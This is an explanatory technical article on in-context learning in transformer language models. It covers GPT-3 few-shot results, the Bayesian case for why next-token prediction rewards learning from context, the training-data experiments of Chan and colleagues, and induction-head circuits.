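# In-context learning as a general learning algorithm produced by next-token prediction

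## What in-context learning is and how it was discovered

In-context learning is a language model's improvement at a task through information in its input, without any change to its parameters. For example, if the input gives a few English phrases with their French translations and ends with an untranslated phrase, a capable model will continue the text with the missing translation. The model retains nothing from the examples once the text is gone. Researchers noticed the ability in 2019 and measured it in 2020, in models that OpenAI had trained only to predict the next piece of a text.

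### Tokens, loss and attention

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, illustrate the ability with a prompt much like this one:

hello -> bonjour, thank you -> merci, goodbye ->

A language model splits such a string into tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Usually a common word is a single token and a rare word is split into several. At every position, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After the last arrow, a good prediction puts most of the probability on the first token of "au revoir".

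Training compares these predictions with real text. The penalty for one prediction is the cross-entropy loss: the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 nats, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and full certainty in the right token costs nothing. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the average loss is

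$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Gradient descent lowers this average by changing the model's weights (its numerical parameters) in many small steps. The model predicts $x_t$ using only its weights and the context, which consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$.

OpenAI's models are transformers, the type of neural network behind most large language models. A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position and revises these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the step at which information passes from one position to another. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For the current position $i$, the head scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by how well its key matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores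 into positive shares that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In the translation prompt, a head at the final arrow could have a query that matches the keys at "bonjour" and "merci", and so bring in the information that French words follow arrows. Another head could fetch "goodbye". The arithmetic allows this much; which heads do what in a real model is a matter for experiment.

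Training fixes the matrices, but the model computes new queries, keys, values and shares for every context. If "hola" and "gracias" replace the French words, the same weights can produce "adiós". Completing the French prompt therefore takes two kinds of learning. During training, the model stored the correspondence between "goodbye" and "au revoir" in its parameters, which is in-weights learning. It learns from the context that this prompt calls for French, which is in-context learning.

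Fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a language model before 2020, also changes the model's weights. Engineers train the model further on labelled examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and the changes remain after training. In-context learning needs far fewer examples and leaves the weights unchanged.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave the first sign of in-context learning. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), OpenAI's researchers tested it on reading comprehension, translation, summarization and question answering without fine-tuning it for any of them, and plotted the scores against model size. Most of the scores were poor. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, reported that the earlier approach scored 4% on Natural Questions,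 a set of factual questions, and described it as far inferior to fine-tuning. The paper also noted that GPT-2 could translate between French and English to some extent, although OpenAI had filtered its training text down to English and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

Brown and colleagues had reason to expect larger models to be better at in-context learning, because a model that adapts through its context must already hold many skills in its parameters, and prediction loss was known to fall smoothly as models grew. They trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3. They tested the models in three settings, always with frozen weights. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit in the context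 (2,048 tokens for GPT-3), usually between 10 and 100.

Two of their tasks show the range of effects that demonstrations had. For two-digit addition, the researchers drew 2,000 random problems, phrased them as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and counted only exact answers as correct. For symbol removal, they inserted a random punctuation mark or space between every two letters of common English words ("s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n") and asked for the original word.

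| Task and model size | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, 125 million | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Two-digit addition, 13 billion | 15.4% | 73.0% | 55.5% |
| Two-digit addition, 175 billion | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Symbol removal, 175 billion | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

Demonstrations barely helped the smallest model but helped the larger ones a great deal. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with size than zero-shot scores. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models may be better at learning from context, though they warned against treating the aggregate as a rigorous measure. The addition scores show one reason for the warning. The few-shot advantage over zero-shot rises from 1.3 points at 125 million parameters to 40 points at 13 billion, then falls to 23 points at 175 billion because the largest model can do most of the sums from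 an instruction alone. More demonstrations don't always help either, as the 13-billion-parameter model did worse with many than with one.

On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, demonstrations lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%. The zero-shot prompts had a different format, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a single demonstration lowered accuracy at every model size, perhaps because the models needed several to recognize the fill-in-the-blank pattern.

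Brown and colleagues' definition of in-context learning deliberately leaves open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognizes one it already knows. GPT-3 scored 76.9% on addition with no demonstration, so it already had the skill, and the demonstrations may only have clarified the format and task. Symbol removal is harder to explain this way, because GPT-3 could barely do it from an instruction and such strings are unlikely to be common on the web. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model does appear to learn tasks of this kind at test time, though they could not be certain that the training text contained nothing similar. GPT-3 failed at some other tasks however many demonstrations it was given. When asked to restore words spelled backwards, it got only 0.44% right in the few-shot setting.

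In 2020, GPT-3's few-shot results were mixed when compared with those of fine-tuned systems. It scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, where the best fine-tuned system in the comparison scored 68.0%, but only 29.9% on Natural Questions, where the best scored 44.5%. GPT-3 is functionally similar to GPT-2 but much larger, with 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion, and 570 gigabytes of training text, up from 40. In the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), participants found it remarkable that the new abilities came from scaling alone.

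### Two definitions and a broader one

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the term "in-context learning". The first is performance on a task after demonstrations, as in the GPT-3 experiments. The second, which the paper traces to work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, is a fall in loss at later token positions. The 500th token of a document is on average easier to predict than the 50th because more text precedes it. The second definition has the advantage of not requiring a choice of task, but Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behaviour.

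The two tend to occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, words such as "pigment" and "bison" become likelier as a long article about cave paintings proceeds, and a crude model that only tracks which words have occurred can exploit this. Its loss falls along the document, so it learns in context by the second definition, but it would fail on the French prompt.

Suppose a small language model has a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, while a larger one has 2.5 and 2.1. Loss drops by 0.4 nats in both, so they are equal by this measure. But the larger model may be much better at learning a task from five examples, because such prompts are a tiny share of ordinary text and barely affect the average loss. A claim that some mechanism explains "most in-context learning" can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

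Lampinen and colleagues propose a definition that covers both. They say that any set of sequences in which context non-trivially lowers the loss on later predictions produces some kind of in-context learning. "Non-trivially" means that the best possible predictor with access to everything so far beats the best possible predictor that sees only the current observation and the time step. Including the time step rules out cases such as a fixed list, where the time step alone is enough to predict the next item.

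The simplest task that counts as in-context learning is a memory task in which a network receives a vector and must reproduce it after a delay. A trained network can do this with vectors that never occurred in training, so it learns something new in a minimal sense. Handling grammar also counts. In "Boys who Fred chases feed cats", the verb "feed" is plural because its subject is "boys", several words earlier, and simple networks could handle such sentences by 1991. More complex examples include translating from demonstrations, following instructions, playing a role and continuing a time series.

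A definition this wide could make the term empty, an objection that Lampinen and colleagues address. They start from a case that most people would accept as learning, in which a model meets a truly novel definition in its context and then uses it to answer questions. They argue that it is a small step from there to a model that works out which new character a pronoun refers to. Their argument for continuity between these cases is persuasive, but if almost any use of context counts, whether a model learns in context is no longer an interesting question. The important question is then how far the learning generalizes to new tasks, new ways of presenting them, and new uses of what the model has picked up.

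### Learning on two time scales

Neural networks could learn with fixed weights before the transformer was invented. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which training on many tasks produces a procedure for learning new ones. *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) did this with recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state, a vector that serves as memory, from each step to the next. Earlier approaches used evolutionary search, which limited them to models with few free parameters. Gradient descent made larger models feasible.

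One of the tasks was to learn quadratic functions. At each step the network received a new input together with the correct answer for the previous input, and had to predict the answer for the new one. The coefficients differed between functions but the weights stayed the same, so the network could only store what it learned about the current function in its hidden state. In *Are LSTMs good few-shot learners?*, Huisman, Moerland and colleagues (2023) describe the same approach for the LSTM, a recurrent network with a more durable memory. The LSTM takes in examples of a new task with their correct outputs, and its later predictions depend on the resulting hidden state. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a more general approach, in which networks rewrite their own weights, but Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* that this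 generality makes the learning rules very hard to train.

Such a system learns on two time scales. A slow outer loop changes the weights over many tasks, and a fast inner loop changes only the network's activations within one sequence. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 this way, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner one. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends this description. It defines in-context learning as the property of having several nested levels of learning, and it counts pretraining itself as a case of in-context learning, with the entire training corpus as the context. On this view, a transformer combines two extremes, with attention adapting at every token and the feed-forward layers, which hold long-term knowledge, never changing after training. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to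 form new lasting memories.

This idea is more useful for designing models that keep learning after deployment than for explaining existing models. In existing models, the two kinds of learning use different mechanisms and, as Lampinen and colleagues stress, generalize differently.

The 2001 networks and GPT-3 differ in how their training data was prepared, and much of the later argument depends on this difference. Hochreiter and colleagues chose a family of tasks, arranged every training sequence as a series of inputs and answers, and trained the networks directly on the ability they wanted. This is meta-trained in-context learning. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on web pages, books and Wikipedia, which nobody had arranged to teach in-context learning, and the model developed the ability anyway. Olsson and colleagues call this emergent in-context learning. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues,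 2026) uses "emergent" differently, for phenomena that do not appear in smaller models, and lists in-context learning among them. From here on, "emergent" refers to the training data and implies nothing about model size.

Meta-trained models are much easier to study because the experimenter knows which function produced the examples and can compare the network's answer with the best possible one. But success with these models shows only that a network can acquire a certain learning procedure when its training rewards precisely that procedure. Researchers need separate evidence to determine whether training on ordinary text leads a language model to the same procedure, or whether it makes the model a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that itself carries out optimization.

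Under the broad definition used by Lampinen and colleagues, ordinary text is closer to a curated mixture of tasks than it seems, because it also contains many small tasks. They also make clear that training on such a mixture doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to adapt. A model that can rely on memorized answers or shortcuts often fails to learn this, so much depends on what the text contains and how often earlier context helps predict what comes next.

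## Why training on prediction rewards learning from the context

A predictor trained on unlabeled sequences from many different sources can lower its loss by inferring each sequence's source from its earlier tokens. This follows from just the loss function and some variety in the data, so it applies to GPT-3 as well as to a small network trained on coin flips. But the argument describes the best possible predictor, and a trained network may perform worse or reach a low loss in another way.

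### The argument from hidden sources

Every text has regularities that come from factors outside it, such as its language, its subject and its author's habits. We call these factors together the text's source, $\theta$. A large body of text contains sequences from many sources, and the prior $\pi(\theta)$ is the share of sequences that come from source $\theta$.

The model has no direct access to $\theta$. Its weights are the same for every text, so they can store what the sources are like and how common each one is, but not which one produced the current text. The model can only infer that from the tokens so far.

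The loss favours a predictor that uses this information. Suppose that after a certain context the next token has the true distribution $p$, and the model predicts $q$. Its expected cross-entropy loss is

$$-\sum_x p(x) \ln q(x) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the part of the loss that no predictor can avoid. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero if $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise. The lowest expected loss therefore goes to the predictor that gives each token its actual probability given everything before it. For a mixture of sources, that probability is

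$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \int p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, d\theta, \qquad p(\theta \mid x_{<t}) \propto \pi(\theta) \prod_{s<t} p(x_s \mid x_{<s}, \theta),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This is the Bayes-optimal predictor. It averages the predictions of all the sources and weights each by its posterior probability $p(\theta \mid x_{<t})$, which is high for sources that are common and that make the tokens so far likely. As the context grows, the posterior shifts and the predictions shift with it, although the formula and the prior stay fixed.

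The result depends on the data coming from several sources and on the model not being told which source produced each sequence. If every sequence came from one source, the weights could store that source's regularities, and there would be no source to infer. If each sequence began with a label naming its source, the later tokens would add no information about which source it was.

The notion of a source is loose for natural text, because nobody can list the sources of the web or say where one ends and the next begins. But whatever process produced the text, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the true conditional probability of each next token. Treating the text as a mixture of sources explains why that probability should change with the context in a way that looks like learning. The set of sources can be as small as two coins or as large as all computer programs, as in Solomonoff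 induction.

### A coin of unknown bias

Imagine a bag of coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each training sequence, someone draws a coin and flips it many times. The hidden source is the coin's bias $b$, its probability of heads, and the prior is uniform. After $h$ heads in $t$ flips, the posterior density is proportional to $b^h(1-b)^{t-h}$, and the average of $b$ under this density gives the best prediction:

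$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{\int_0^1 b^{h+1}(1-b)^{t-h}\,db}{\int_0^1 b^{h}(1-b)^{t-h}\,db} = \frac{h+1}{t+2}.$$

After 3 heads in 4 flips, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. This is a little below the observed share of 3/4 because four flips can't rule out a coin closer to fair.

The table follows the predictor on a coin with a bias of 0.8.

| Flips so far | Best probability of heads | Expected loss on the next flip (nats) |
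|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| H | 2/3 | 0.544 |
| H H | 3/4 | 0.507 |
| H H T | 3/5 | 0.592 |
| H H T H | 2/3 | 0.544 |
| 32 heads in 40 | 33/42 | 0.501 |

A predictor that ignores the context does best by giving heads a probability of 1/2, the average bias in the bag, and its loss is 0.693 nats on every flip. A predictor that has learned this coin's bias of 0.8 has an average loss of $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx 0.500$ nats. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss on this coin by up to 0.193 nats a flip by making the network sensitive to earlier flips. The possible reduction is about the same over the whole bag, where a predictor that knew every bias would have an average loss of 0.5 nats. But learning from the context doesn't reduce the loss on every coin. On a fair coin, a learner that has seen two heads and a tail gives heads a probability of 3/5, and its expected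 loss on the next flip is 0.714 nats, slightly more than that of the predictor that ignores the context.

Most of the reduction in loss comes early in the context. Liu, Tang and Huang (2026) derive the rate in *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling*. If the task has $K$ unknown parameters and the demonstrations are as informative about them as the query is sensitive to them, the excess over the unavoidable loss approaches $K/(2n)$ as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. For a coin, $K$ is 1, so the excess is about 0.005 nats after 100 flips.

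Their derivation assumes that the model infers the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the demonstrations most probable. With little data, this can produce very poor predictions. For example, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has a 41% chance of landing heads on four flips in a row. Maximum likelihood then assigns tails a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite if tails comes up next. The Bayes-optimal predictor instead assigns heads a probability of 5/6.

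### Networks trained on problems with known answers

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, made this argument for memory-based networks like those of Hochreiter and colleagues. They showed that log loss selects the Bayesian mixture, using the coin predictor as an example. They also claimed that the network's memory should come to work as a state machine, which changes state with each input and whose states each summarize the past well enough for prediction. For coins, the numbers of heads and tails are enough.

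A language model's training text is not divided into tasks. Ortega and colleagues called adaptation that arises under these conditions "spontaneous meta-learning" and argued that a single stream of data can produce it. They cautioned that their argument depends on a very strong assumption, that training finds the predictor with the lowest loss.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), tested how far that assumption holds on small problems. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks, including coin flips, rolls of three-sided dice and draws from a normal distribution, and on four bandit tasks, in which the network repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Each training sequence lasted 20 steps and used newly drawn task parameters. The researchers chose these tasks because they could compute the optimal strategy for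 each and compare the network with it.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal strategies, giving virtually the same probabilities on the prediction tasks and earning nearly the same rewards on the bandit tasks. Training runs that started from different random weights differed at first and then converged on the same behaviour. In Mikulik and colleagues' plotted examples, networks trained on 20 steps also stayed close to optimal when run for 30.

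This is good evidence that gradient descent can find a Bayes-optimal learner under favourable conditions. The researchers trained the networks directly on the ability they were testing, using tasks with only a few unknown quantities and unlimited new cases. Mikulik and colleagues say the result requires that the network can represent the optimal strategy and that training converges to it. Either condition may fail for a language model, whose optimal predictor nobody can compute.

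### Memorizing as an alternative to inferring

Training data is finite, so the predictor with the lowest training loss is optimal for the tasks that happened to be in the sample. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) distinguishes the in-weights and in-context regimes by the model's prior over tasks. In the in-weights regime, the model behaves as if the only possible tasks were those in its training set, while in the in-context regime it uses the full distribution from which those tasks were drawn.

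A predictor that is optimal for its training tasks can do worse on a new task than one that ignores the context. Suppose the training set contains only two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. The optimal predictor for this set uses the context only to decide between the two. On a new coin with a bias of 0.6, it soon assigns nearly all its probability to a bias of 0.8. Its expected loss is then 0.778 nats per flip, compared with 0.693 if it ignored the context. Finding how many training tasks a model needs before it generalizes beyond them requires experiments on task diversity.

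Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, built training data that let a model memorize labels instead of using the context. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a final image whose label a 12-layer transformer had to predict. In the basic setup, every character kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the final image's character and one other character each appeared three times among the first eight images. The second character prevented the model from succeeding by repeating the most common label. The other sequences contained random characters.

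The researchers then tested the two kinds of learning separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model four drawings each of two characters it had never seen, with one character randomly labelled 0 and the other 1. The model had to label another drawing of one of them, and guessing would be right half the time. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels and kept the character to be labelled out of the context, so guessing would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

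With fixed labels, this problem has no hidden source. A model that has memorized every label can answer whether or not the sequence is bursty. A model that only copies from the context has no correct label to copy in most non-bursty sequences, because eight random pairs drawn from 1,600 characters include the right one only about 0.5% of the time. Memorizing therefore gives the lowest loss. The transformers still learned in context, and did so more strongly when more of the sequences were bursty.

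The number of characters also mattered. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the researchers raised the number from 100 to 1,600, and improved again at 12,800, which they reached by rotating and flipping the images. In-weights learning fell at the same time. This must be partly because a copying procedure, once learned, works for every character, whereas the model has to memorize each label separately and sees each one less often when there are more of them. That can't be the whole reason, because the model with 1,600 characters memorized more slowly even when Chan and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of exposures to each character.

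Two further changes brought the data closer to language, in which words have several meanings and a meaning can take many forms. The first gave each character several possible labels, and the researchers picked one at random for each sequence. This restores a hidden source. With $k$ equally likely labels, a model that relies on its weights alone has an average loss of at least $\ln k$ nats on the final image. A model that also uses the context can reduce its loss by that amount if the context shows which label was picked. In-context learning grew stronger, as expected from the Bayesian argument. It also tended to grow stronger with the second change, which made the drawings of each character vary more. This surprised the researchers. Variation makes both in-context learning and memorizing harder, but it hampered memorizing more.

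Most of these models were good at either learning in context or memorizing, while large language models are good at both. Chan and colleagues got a model to do both by making some characters much more common than others. They used a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the character ranked $r$ is proportional to $1/r^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$, all characters were equally common, and the model learned in context but memorized nothing. As $\alpha$ increased, in-context learning weakened and the model memorized the ten most common characters. At $\alpha = 1$ it did both well, though it never memorized the rare characters. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of about 1, but the researchers warned that the best value may differ between training setups.

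Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters, trained on the same sequences, never did better than chance at in-context learning. Recurrent networks don't lack the ability in general, since Mikulik and colleagues' LSTMs had learned in context without difficulty, though counting coin flips needs far less memory than matching a drawing against eight labelled ones. On the drawing task, learning in context would have lowered the loss equally for both architectures, but only the transformers learned to do it, and the Bayesian argument can't explain why.

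These experiments support the idea that ordinary text can teach in-context learning, because text is bursty, has a long tail of rare words and reuses words with different meanings. They also show that a model can apply a procedure learned from fixed labels to characters it has never seen. The setup still differs from that of a language model, because the loss covered only the final label and the test paired new characters with two familiar labels.

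In some of Chan and colleagues' runs, in-context learning weakened as training continued. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using synthetic data on which either in-context or in-weights learning could give the right answer. In-context learning appeared first, then in-weights learning replaced it while the training loss kept falling. They found this pattern across a range of model sizes and datasets. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model is keeping its ability to learn from context. Singh and colleagues point out that this matters for developers who train small models for longer than usual to make them cheap to run.

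The implications for language models are less clear. It makes sense for in-context learning to fade if training repeats the same items with the same labels often enough for the model to memorize them. But ordinary text keeps introducing new names, definitions and formats, which the model can learn only from the context. In-context learning therefore probably persists for such material and fades, if at all, for facts that recur. This is a guess based on the structure of the data, and experiments with fixed synthetic labels can't confirm it.

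### Rare tasks in the training data

The Bayes-optimal formula also implies that a model should learn some new tasks faster than others. A task that is rare under the prior starts with little weight, so it takes more evidence to bring it to the fore. Azizian and Hasan turn this into a bound. They represent each task as a vector $\theta$ and the training data as a mixture of tasks with prior density $\pi$. After $T$ examples of a true task $\theta^*$, the expected distance between the tasks favoured by the posterior and the true one is at most

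$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,T}\,\ln\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\ln T}{T}\right),$$

where $\rho$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the exact measure of distance.

The term $\ln(1/\pi(\theta^*))$ depends on the tails of the prior, meaning how quickly the density falls away from typical tasks. For a task ten standard deviations from the centre of a one-dimensional prior with a variance of 1, the term is about 50.9 if the prior is normal and about 9.7 if it is a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. With the heavy-tailed prior, the main part of the bound therefore falls to a given level with about a fifth as many examples.

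Heavy tails also have a drawback. Azizian and Hasan's other theorem bounds the gap between a model's loss on its training tasks and its loss on new ones. The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the number of training tasks $N$, but heavier tails loosen it because a few extreme tasks can distort a small sample. The required number of tasks also grows when the items within a sequence depend strongly on one another, as words do.

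The researchers trained transformers on linear regression, using priors with equal variance but different tails, and tested them on tasks shifted away from the training distribution. When every training step used a new task, the light-tailed prior gave the lowest error for small shifts, while the heavy-tailed priors did better for large ones. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when there were few training tasks. An experiment on sequences with long memory confirmed the effect of dependence, since cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error for the most strongly dependent sequences but barely changed it for the least dependent.

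Azizian and Hasan suggest that the same trade-off applies to text and cite Chan and colleagues' results as consistent with it, but those results match the theory only loosely. In the Omniglot experiments, in-context learning was strongest when all characters were equally common, and it weakened as the distribution became more skewed. The two papers also use "tail" differently, since Chan and colleagues varied how often each character occurred, whereas the theory concerns how far a task lies from typical ones. The numerical experiments support the theory well enough, but its extension to language is still a conjecture. The first theorem also describes the Bayes-optimal predictor, so it applies to a trained model only to the extent that the model approximates that predictor.

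### One set of predictions, several algorithms

Even a perfect match with the Bayes-optimal predictor wouldn't reveal how a network computes its answers. Several procedures produce the coin predictions exactly. One keeps a count of heads and a count of flips and works out $(h+1)/(t+2)$. Another stores every flip and, at each step, averages them all together with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail. This resembles what an attention head does when it gives equal shares to all earlier positions. A third keeps only its latest prediction $p$ and the number of flips $t$ behind it. When the next flip $x$ arrives (1 for heads, 0 for tails), it corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error:

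$$p \leftarrow p + \frac{x - p}{t+3}.$$

After two heads and a tail, for example, $p$ is 3/5, and another head raises it to $3/5 + (2/5)/6 = 2/3$. This correction is a step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-p)^2$ with a shrinking step size. An observer who saw only the predictions couldn't tell whether the network was counting, averaging or doing gradient descent.

Mikulik and colleagues trained a second network to translate their LSTMs' internal states into those of the optimal strategy. The translated states gave almost exactly the same outputs as the originals. Translation in the other direction worked less well, likely because the LSTMs stored more information than the task required, which the loss does not penalize. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead the optimal strategy to the same state, since only the counts matter, but they may leave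 an LSTM in two different states, and no translation can turn one state into two.

Similar internal states are also weak evidence on their own. The states of untrained LSTMs often translated about as well as those of trained ones, probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. The trained networks differed in how they used their states to make predictions. To find out which procedure a transformer uses, researchers therefore have to trace the computation itself by identifying the attention heads that carry it out and disabling them to see what changes.

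## Induction heads and other attention circuits behind in-context learning

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in the context. If token B once followed token A, and A has just appeared again, the head raises the probability of B. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described these heads, in two-layer transformers. Olsson and colleagues then proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Later experiments support part of this claim if in-context learning means that loss is lower at later tokens in the text. For few-shot tasks, a different group of heads seems to matter more.

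### How an induction head works

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they measure on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first, prefix matching, means that when the current token has occurred before, the head gives a large share of its attention to the token that came right after the earlier occurrence. The second, copying, means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to, where a logit is the score that the final softmax converts into a probability. Random tokens make this a strict test because the model can't rely on which words usually go together.

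An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head. In the sequence A B … A, the two work together as follows:

1. At B, the previous-token head attends to the position just before and adds information about A to the vector at B. This vector now carries the mark "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry this mark, so the head attends to B.
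3. The induction head brings information about B to the current position, which raises the logit of B.

The arithmetic of attention shows why the mark is necessary. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the vectors for the two tokens, and let $M$ be the matrix by which the previous-token head transforms what it moves. Leaving aside positions and other heads, the induction head's score for attending from the second A to B is proportional to

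$$(W_Q e_A)\cdot W_K(e_B + M e_A) = (W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K e_B) + (W_Q e_A)\cdot(W_K M e_A),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. The first term depends on the pair of tokens A and B, and training has fixed its value for every pair. The second term compares the current token with the token before B. Training can make this term large whenever the two are the same, so the rule works even for tokens that never occurred together in the training data. Elhage and colleagues found this structure in the weights of a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. They also confirmed that its induction heads attended to the right positions in a random sequence repeated three times.

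In an ordinary model with one layer, no earlier head can supply the mark, so the second term is missing. The score depends only on the two tokens and their positions, not on whether B followed A in this text. One-layer models can still copy in a cruder way. For example, a head may attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", helping to complete "keep … in mind". But the information it brings from "keep" doesn't depend on the current token, so a head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their models.

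Two attention layers can form an induction head in more than one way. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another method in GPT-2, in which the earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The later head then attends to the next position, which holds B. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour partly because the underlying circuit is hard to trace in large models.

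### From literal copying to similar patterns

Literal copying can't complete a prompt whose last item is new. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models use the same circuit with looser matching. If the last item, A, resembles an earlier item, A\*, that was followed by B\*, the head raises the probability of a B that relates to A as B\* relates to A\*. This requires only that the keys and queries carry abstract features, such as a word's meaning, so that the second term of the score is large for similar tokens as well as identical ones.

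They gave three examples from a model with 13 billion parameters. One head copied literal text. A second followed a sentence through its English, French and German versions, attending to the word in the earlier version that corresponded to the next word. The third handled a small classification task. Each line of the prompt paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and a digit from 0 to 3 marked the combination, as in "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2". On average, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the correct type, compared with about 25% if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels.

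All three heads also passed the test on repeated random tokens. The translation head scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, compared with 0.89 for the literal head. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process the translation head's output further. The examples show that some heads do both literal and looser matching, but because the researchers picked them by hand, the examples can't show how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

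If an induction head matched more loosely, it would be a kind of nearest-neighbour method, which predicts the outcome of the most similar earlier case. Some theorists instead interpret it as one step of gradient descent. A nearest-neighbour method improves as the text contains more cases, so induction heads should make later tokens easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues tested this by following models through training.

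### The phase change in training

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, each trained once. Some were small models of one to six layers, either with feed-forward layers or with attention only, and others formed a series from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper tracked each model's in-context learning score, which is how much lower the loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, averaged over many texts.

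In models with more than one layer, the score was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Olsson and colleagues place the rise between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, although it came at about 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed during the same window, and the training loss showed a bump, the only part of the curve where the loss began to fall faster. The researchers call this a phase change. One-layer models formed no induction heads, showed no bump and never learned much in context.

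The changes in individual predictions are also consistent with induction heads. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and an induction head would predict it again.

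To go beyond correlation, the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads. In this "smeared key" design, each head mixes the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that the model learns for each head and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing share between 0 and 1. The key at B can now contain information about A without help from a previous-token head. As predicted, the one-layer model went through the phase change and learned in context, and the two-layer model did so earlier than usual. This is good evidence that in-context learning of this kind requires matching on the preceding token. But the change could also help circuits other than induction heads that use information about the previous token.

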